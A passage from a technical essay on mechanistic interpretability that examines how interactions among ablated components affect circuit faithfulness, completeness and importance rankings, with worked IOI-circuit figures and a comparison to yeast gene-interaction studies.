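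SPEX chooses its combinations of ablations so that the coefficients fall into groups, and the runs reveal only each group's total. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. To find which interaction that coefficient belongs to, the researcher repeats the runs with certain components switched from present to absent or the reverse. The total changes sign only if the interaction includes an odd number of the switched components. Repeating this with enough different sets of components reveals every member of the interaction. Kang and colleagues choose these sets using an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers a message from a noisy signal, so the search can tolerate some misleading measurements. With 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 runs.

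ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that a large interaction usually has large interactions among its subsets. In two tasks where Butler and colleagues could check this, over 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one member from a large interaction also had large interactions. The method fits gradient-boosted trees to the results of random ablations, then extracts the coefficients from the trees. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions.

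Most of these experiments masked words, sentences or image patches in the input. Butler and colleagues also treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as inputs, studying separate groups of three layers from the beginning, middle and end of the model. They set random combinations of the 96 heads in each group to zero and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the fitted model to decide which heads to keep. The pruned network answered new questions more accurately than one pruned with an additive model or the best of 5,000 random choices.

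Interactions made up a larger share of the fitted model in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. This is weaker evidence about how the network works than about how to prune it. A head's output cannot affect other heads in the same layer, and in the last three layers little computation remains in which the heads' outputs could interact. Measuring accuracy can also create interactions that are absent from the logits, so repeating the experiment with logit differences would show how much of the trend remains.

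How sparse the interactions are also depends on how they are written. A ten-way OR gate is a single interaction when measured from the intact model, but all 1,024 of its Walsh-Hadamard coefficients are nonzero, and all but one are tiny. Kang and colleagues nevertheless avoid the intact-model form because its terms overlap, which amplifies noise. This gate is also hard to detect by sampling, because if each component is missing half the time, only one run in 1,024 removes all ten. Pure parity, where the output depends on whether an odd number of components is present, has one large coefficient, but no smaller subset of those components has a large one. SPEX can therefore find it, but the trees in ProxySPEX have difficulty doing so.

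### Sixteen transporter genes

Geneticists have sampled combinations in a similar way. In *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network*, Celaj, Gebbia and colleagues (2019) studied 16 yeast genes for transporters, proteins that can pump drugs out of the cell. They crossed a strain lacking all 16 with one that had them all, so each offspring inherited a random subset of the deletions. This gave 5,353 usable strains, covering about 8% of the 65,536 possible combinations. DNA barcodes let the researchers grow the strains together and track each one's resistance to 16 drugs.

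A regression model showed interactions among three or more genes for 14 of the drugs, and 11 genes took part in at least one five-gene interaction. Interactions of this size also occur outside engineered strains. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, crossed two yeast strains with smooth colonies and found that about 2% of the offspring had rough ones. The trait required particular variants of five genes at once, although some offspring were rough with a different combination. Deleting any one of the five genes from a rough strain made its colonies smooth, as in an AND gate.

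Celaj and colleagues then replaced their long list of interactions with a model of the transporters. In the model, each transporter has an activity, which other transporters can raise or lower, and each active transporter removes certain drugs. The fitted model has 71 nonzero parameters for 85,648 measurements, and its predictions correlate with the data at 0.96. With small extensions, it accounts for 44 of the 54 pairwise interactions. Of these 44, 13 come from transporters that remove the same drug in parallel, 26 from one transporter inhibiting another, and five from effects on something outside the 16 genes.

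Deleting *SNQ2*, *YBT1*, *YCF1* and *YOR1* together makes yeast highly resistant to the antifungal drug fluconazole, but only if *PDR5* is present. An extended version of the model predicted that the four deletions would indirectly raise *PDR5* activity 2.1-fold. This led the researchers to measure the gene's messenger RNA, which had risen 2.1-fold. A table of three-way and four-way interactions would have described the resistance without showing where to look for its cause. Interpretability researchers could do the same by fitting a small circuit with named connections to the results of random ablations, though they would need some idea of the mechanism first.

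### Replacements from the same prompt or different prompts

A researcher who resamples two components can take the replacement outputs from one other prompt or from two. The essay *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, by MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, uses this choice to define interactions. GCPD and GWPD stand for the generalized cumulant and generalized Wick product decompositions. Their companion paper, *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), gives the general formulas.

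Let $f(X,Y)$ be the behaviour measure when two components have outputs $X$ and $Y$. The average interaction in the cumulant version is

$$K_f(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same prompt}}[f(X,Y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{different prompts}}[f(X,Y)].$$

If $f$ is a product, this is the ordinary covariance. For an additive $f$ it is zero, because it then makes no difference whether the two outputs come from the same prompt.

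Suppose both components are 1 on half the prompts and both are 0 on the rest. An OR gate then averages ½ when its inputs come from the same prompt and ¾ when they come from different prompts, so $K_f$ is −¼. For an AND gate, the averages are ½ and ¼, so $K_f$ is +¼. In general, when the replacements are independent, $K_f$ is the negative of the interaction between the two ablations, averaged over prompts.

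The Wick version explains the output on one particular prompt, with outputs $x$ and $y$:

$$\omega_f(x,y) = f(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Y f(x,Y) - \mathbb{E}_X f(X,y) + \mathbb{E}_{X,Y\text{ independent}} f(X,Y) - K_f(X,Y).$$

The first four terms are the familiar double-ablation comparison, with the sign reversed. Subtracting $K_f$ removes the average interaction, so $\omega_f$ measures how far the interaction on this prompt departs from that average. In the OR example, the interaction is the same on every prompt, so $\omega_f$ is always zero, and a researcher who computed only $\omega_f$ would miss the redundancy. It is better suited to flagging new inputs on which components interact differently from how they did on data that people had checked, which is the use MacLeod and colleagues propose.

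Both decompositions extend to more components, but the number of terms grows quickly. The Wick version has a term for every subset, and the cumulant version has one for every way of dividing the components into groups, which is 115,975 for ten components. A researcher can leave most terms unmeasured, but MacLeod and colleagues warn that this amounts to assuming those terms are zero. As a first check that needs few measurements, they suggest comparing the joint effect of a whole set with the sum of its components' individual effects, although a match could also mean that interactions cancel out.

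### States the model never meets

All these methods use runs with many components missing, which never happens in the network's normal operation. If a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with a probability of one half, about 95% of the runs will lack between 60 and 84 heads. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training, so an interaction measured in these runs may reflect how the network breaks down rather than how it normally works.

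The studies show signs of this. Ghorbani and Zou had to treat heavily ablated networks as dead, and *Structure is not mechanism* warns that full ablation can push a model into a nonlinear failure. Even the six-neuron enumeration removes almost all the other MLP neurons in six layers, so its 64 results describe the six neurons in that reduced network.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to prune a third of the heads should sample networks that lack a third of their heads, because those are the networks they need predictions for, while someone who wants to explain the intact model needs to sample networks closer to it.

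Resample ablation keeps each output realistic on its own, but if the replacements are drawn independently, they may form a combination that no prompt produces. Taking every replacement from the same second prompt avoids some of these mismatches and makes the fully ablated state an ordinary run on that prompt, but partly ablated states still mix outputs from the two prompts.

Celaj and colleagues handled a similar problem by excluding 437 strains that grew poorly even without any drug. An interpretability researcher could likewise discard runs in which the network has lost its general ability to predict text, and study the IOI task in the rest. The researcher would have to filter on something other than the IOI score, because discarding every run with a low IOI score would remove the strongest redundancies from the data.

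The most direct remedy is to ablate fewer components at a time, but any given combination is then rarely ablated together. The table shows how many runs it takes, on average, for a given pair or triple of heads to be ablated together 20 times.

| Chance of ablating each head | Average number missing out of 144 | Runs for a pair | Runs for a triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 80 | 160 |
| 10% | 14.4 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

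Each run gives data on many pairs at once, so 2,000 runs would cover all the pairs about equally well. A full pairwise screen would take 10,296 runs, but the smaller sample can separate the pairs' effects only if most interactions are small. A researcher can also fit the model at one ablation rate and test it at another. If coefficients learned with half the heads ablated also predict the results of ablating only two or three, the heavy ablations have not distorted them much.

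## When single-component rankings and circuits can be trusted

Most researchers who look for circuits score each component or connection by itself, keep those with high scores, and check the result by ablating all the others together. Few sample subsets of components. Each score measures the effect of a single intervention, but the check also depends on every interaction among the discarded parts.

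### Faithfulness is a joint ablation

A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. If $C$ is the circuit and $\bar C$ is the rest of the model, the resulting loss is an ordinary joint effect:

$$E(\bar C) = \sum_{i \in \bar C} E(i) + \sum_{T \subseteq \bar C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

Low scores for the discarded components guarantee only that each term in the first sum is small. The IOI circuit leaves out 118 heads. If ablating each one lowered performance by 0.012 logits and none interacted, ablating them all would lower it by 1.4 logits. Interactions can make the drop larger or smaller.

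*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured the joint effects for the IOI circuit on 1,000 prompts, taking the replacement outputs from prompts with three unrelated names.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Without interaction, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19 logits. It actually lowers it by 3.68, so the interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52 (the figures are rounded). Ablating every head lowers the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone, and this holds on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated.

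A likely explanation is that only attention heads carry information between positions. With all of them replaced, nothing at the end of the prompt depends on which names the sentence contains, so the model should favour neither. The intact logit difference averaged 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' original study, so the loss of 3.68 from replacing every head leaves roughly zero. The loss of 4.75 from replacing only the circuit leaves about −1.2, so the other 118 heads favour the wrong name on their own. Dividing the circuit's effect by the effect of all the heads would therefore attribute 129% of the behaviour to the circuit.

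The loss also depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues' 87% faithfulness is a loss of about 0.46 logits under mean ablation. When the replacement activations come from single prompts, the loss for the same 26 heads is about three times as large. A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and how the rest of the model is ablated.

### Completeness

A circuit can be faithful and still omit part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second test, completeness. The researcher removes some set $K$ of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the full model, then compares the two. The circuit is complete if they match for every choice of $K$. When $K$ is empty, the comparison is the faithfulness test.

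The difference between the full model's performance and the circuit's, after both lose $K$, is

$$E(\bar C \cup K) - E(K) = E(\bar C) + I(K, \bar C),$$

where the interaction treats $K$ and $\bar C$ as single components. Completeness thus adds to faithfulness a test for interactions between the circuit and what it leaves out. Take an OR gate with inputs $a$ and $b$, and a circuit that contains only $a$. Ablating $b$ does no damage, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. If $K$ is $a$, the full model still works and the circuit fails, which is a gap of 1.

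A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can try only a few. Gong and colleagues used only the three name movers, and their incompleteness score compares the falls in performance instead of the performance that remains. Faithfulness drops out of this version, which leaves

$$\big|E(\bar C \cup K) - E(\bar C) - E(K)\big| = |I(K, \bar C)|.$$

Their incompleteness of 0.47 for a circuit without backups, and 0.30 for the published circuit, are therefore sizes of an interaction in logits.

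The two versions can give quite different answers. If $K$ is the whole IOI circuit, the gap calculated from the table is 1.07 logits in Wang and colleagues' version, because the faithfulness loss of 1.44 offsets part of the interaction. In the version Gong and colleagues use, the gap is the full interaction of 2.52 logits.

### One branch of an OR gate

How a search handles redundancy depends on the state in which it tests each connection. For two inputs, this is easy to work out using Chen and colleagues' distinction between OR gates, AND gates and additive inputs.

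| Search | OR inputs kept | AND inputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Noise each connection alone and keep the high scores | None | Both |
| Noise connections in turn and leave the discarded ones corrupted | One | Both |
| Denoise each connection alone and keep the high scores | Both | None |
| Combine the noising and denoising results | Both | Both |

The automated search ACDC works as in the second row, so which input of an OR gate it keeps depends on the order in which it tests them.

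Greedy removal has an advantage over ranking by single scores because it accounts for interactions among the connections it discards. It tests each connection with the earlier discards still corrupted, so the changes it records add up exactly to the damage from ablating everything it discarded. The resulting circuit can therefore be faithful even in a highly redundant model, whereas a ranking by single noising scores could drop both of two redundant inputs and break the behaviour. However, the circuit diagram shows only one route where the model has two. The faithfulness test doesn't expose this omission, but the completeness test does if the researcher happens to remove the surviving branch.

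Combining noising with denoising, as Chen and colleagues do, recovers the missing branch only if both branches still have a role in processing the corrupted prompt.

### Different circuits for the same task

One mechanism can yield many circuits if the order of tests decides which connections survive. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and, when "A B C" appears again later, should continue with "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed frequencies. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

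The 75 circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, and the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. The differences between the diagrams therefore don't show that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

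Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that their comparison could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that their analysis separated the two. On the copying task, the comparison could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points for a circuit on its own band. They also did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component.

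They suggest that the circuits vary because the model has connections that can replace each other, and small differences in the tokens determine which of these greedy removal keeps. OR gates would produce this pattern. So would many weak connections with independent effects close to the search's threshold, since noise would then determine which of them pass. Ablating connections that differ between two circuits, first one at a time and then together, would help distinguish these explanations.

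The result of a faithfulness test depends heavily on which connections the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In this study, source-level testing raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It can restore branches that the search dropped, so a high source-level score is weak evidence for the connections in a circuit diagram.

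Circuits can also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) ran a greedy patching search on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, once for each of five pairs of names. Each resulting circuit contained six of 364 components. One head appeared in all five circuits and another in four, but the other 16 components appeared in three or fewer.

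Finding the same circuit every time doesn't show that the circuit is unique, either. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the components that make a model continue a sentence with a person or a thing. They used EAP-IG on three samples of prompts, and the circuits overlapped by 80% to 100%. EAP-IG scores all connections together, so its result doesn't depend on an order of removal. But a method that always selected the same branch of an OR gate would produce equally consistent circuits.

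### Ranking certificates

Researchers often rank components by importance as well as reporting a circuit. Kendiukhov used transformers trained on gene activity in single cells to try to work out how much of such a ranking still holds when components interact.

A plausible ranking of components can fail to predict the effect of ablating them together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked the 324 attention heads of Geneformer by how well their attention matched known relationships between regulator genes and their targets. The intact model had a ROC-AUC of 0.704 for predicting which genes respond when another gene is silenced. Ablating the top 50 heads lowered it to 0.701, a change no larger than chance would explain, while ablating 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The differences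 are tiny, and the ranking came from attention patterns instead of interventions, so the result is more a warning about using attention to judge importance than about patching.

For patching, Kendiukhov measured the gap between the total effect and the sum of the individual effects, then subtracted an allowance for measurement error to get a lower bound on non-additivity. The bound was positive in 10 of 16 pairs of runs, and its median ratio to the total effect was 0.725. A ranking certificate identifies which statements of the form "component A matters more than component B" must hold despite that much interaction. The share of comparisons that could be certified was at most a tenth of what the individual estimates alone would suggest.

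The standard of correctness here is the Shapley value, which differs from a component's single effect by the component's share of its interactions. These differences add up to the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects, but the gap does not determine how they are distributed among the components. Suppose three components have the single effects below and a joint effect of 1.6, so the gap is 0.6.

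| Component | Single effect | Shapley value if only B and C interact | Shapley value if the interaction is three-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

B overtakes A if the interaction is between B and C, but if all three share it equally, every value rises by 0.2 and the order stays the same. Certifying a comparison therefore requires an assumption about how unevenly interactions can be distributed across the components. Under a cautious assumption, very few comparisons can be certified, though the others may still be right.

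Kendiukhov's figures also come only from single-cell models. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for a language model, where the problem could be much larger or smaller. A researcher choosing which component to ablate first in an intact model may prefer single-component effects to Shapley values, in which case a disagreement between the two is not an error.

### Evidence that effects nearly add

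Some sets of components interact very little, such as the three name movers and Gong and colleagues' control heads. Ablating one head from a random set of eight lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.017 with the name movers intact and by 0.009 with all three removed, a change well within the noise. The same removals roughly doubled the average effect of a documented backup head. A single score for a randomly chosen head would therefore usually remain accurate after the name movers are removed. This is only limited reassurance, because heads with almost no effect in either state have little to interact with.

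The effects of important components can also be nearly additive. Khemais found five six-component IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, three of which included both a head and an MLP. In each of those three, Khemais set one head and one MLP to zero, separately and together, and divided the size of the interaction by the sum of the sizes of the two separate effects.

| Names in the prompt | Earlier component | Later component | Relative interaction |
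|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | MLP | Head | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | MLP | Head | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | Head | MLP | 0.066 |

On the Mary and John prompt, the sum of the single effects predicts the joint effect to within about an eighth of that sum. On the Alice and Bob prompt, the error is about a third. Khemais calls the results mixed, and three prompts with one pair of components each are too few to establish a typical interaction size. But the results show that an interaction can be small enough to leave a ranking mostly intact in a model about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small.

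In the animacy study, Punzo and colleagues found little sign of redundancy in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts are unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", where it should be a thing. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models, and ablating other sets of 20 did not cause comparable damage. The researchers then repeated the search twice, once with these core connections deleted and once with the whole circuit deleted, and found no strong backup circuit either time.

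That result is less informative because the core is so close to the input. One of its most important connections runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which prepares information about the verb for later layers. Cutting this connection may remove the input to any backup circuit as well as to the primary one. The second search also relied on EAP-IG, which might miss a weak or scattered backup. The experiment makes a large, self-contained backup circuit unlikely in these models, but later components could still compensate for one another.

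A nearly additive total can also mislead, because large interactions can cancel within it. In the IOI circuit, the single effects of all 26 heads sum to 5.66 logits, and ablating them together has an effect of 4.75. The net interaction is −0.91, or 19% of the joint effect. However, the interactions between S-Inhibition heads and heads that detect the repeated name total −3.49 over 36 pairs, and those between S-Inhibition heads and negative name movers total +2.62 over eight pairs. These two totals mostly cancel, and the circuit has another 281 pairs.

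### Checking a ranking, from cheap to expensive

A researcher who has ablated every head of GPT-2 small can test the ranking in five steps. The run counts are per prompt and assume resample ablation, so the corrupted run already exists.

| Step | Extra runs | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the scale and the ablation method | 0 | Interactions that come only from accuracy or probability | Curvature elsewhere in the model, including the final layer norm |
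| Compare the joint effect with the sum | 1 per set | A large net interaction in that set | Interactions that cancel |
| Compare noising with denoising | 144 | A large net interaction between a head and the rest of the model on these prompts | A backup whose interactions cancel, or a head that behaves the same on both prompts |
| Remove the top three heads and measure the others again | 142 | A large net change in any head's effect when these three fail | Backups for other heads |
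| Ablate every pair | 10,296 | Large interactions between two heads | Interactions that need three or more heads |

**Fixing the scale** comes first because any later comparison depends on it. Runs scored by logit difference can also be scored by probability and loss without being repeated, so a researcher can check whether an interaction changes sign between measures. When an effect is near zero, it is also worth checking that the intervention changed something in the model. In Geneformer, ablating the top-ranked heads shifted the logits 23 times as much as ablating random heads, so an ineffective ablation does not explain the lack of damage.

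**The joint ablation** gives the most information for its compute of the five steps. It is worth running on the discarded components as well as the selected ones, since faithfulness depends on both. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the individual effects by more than the measurement error, the components interact on the chosen scale. A small gap is much weaker evidence that they don't interact, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Splitting the set by layer or suspected role and testing the parts takes only a few more runs. In the IOI circuit, this would separate the S-Inhibition heads and their inputs from the negative name movers.

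Denoising identifies heads whose importance depends on the state of the rest of the network, but it can miss strong backups and flag heads that hardly act as backups. Head 11.2 has almost no mediated interaction, yet it responds more strongly than any other backup when the name movers are removed. Head 10.10 has a clearly negative mediated interaction, but removing the name movers barely changes its effect.

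**The result of removing the top set** depends on which ranking supplies it. Noising ranks S-Inhibition heads 8.6 and 7.9 and induction head 5.5 as the three most important heads in the IOI circuit, while denoising ranks the three name movers highest. Gong and colleagues' conditional screen reliably finds the documented backups when it starts from the name movers, but when it starts from the induction heads, its ROC-AUC is 0.36, worse than a random ranking. A researcher who used only the noising ranking could therefore remove the top heads, see no backups, and wrongly conclude that there are none. Trying the top set from each ranking takes another 142 runs.

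**The pairwise screen** shows which components interact with each other, which none of the steps that take less compute can do. Restricting the screen to the 26 heads of a candidate circuit leaves 325 pairs, but then it can't find a partner outside the circuit. About 16 of those pairs would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. If the claim is about how a later head behaves after an earlier one has changed, the transport contrast tests it more directly than an ordinary double ablation.
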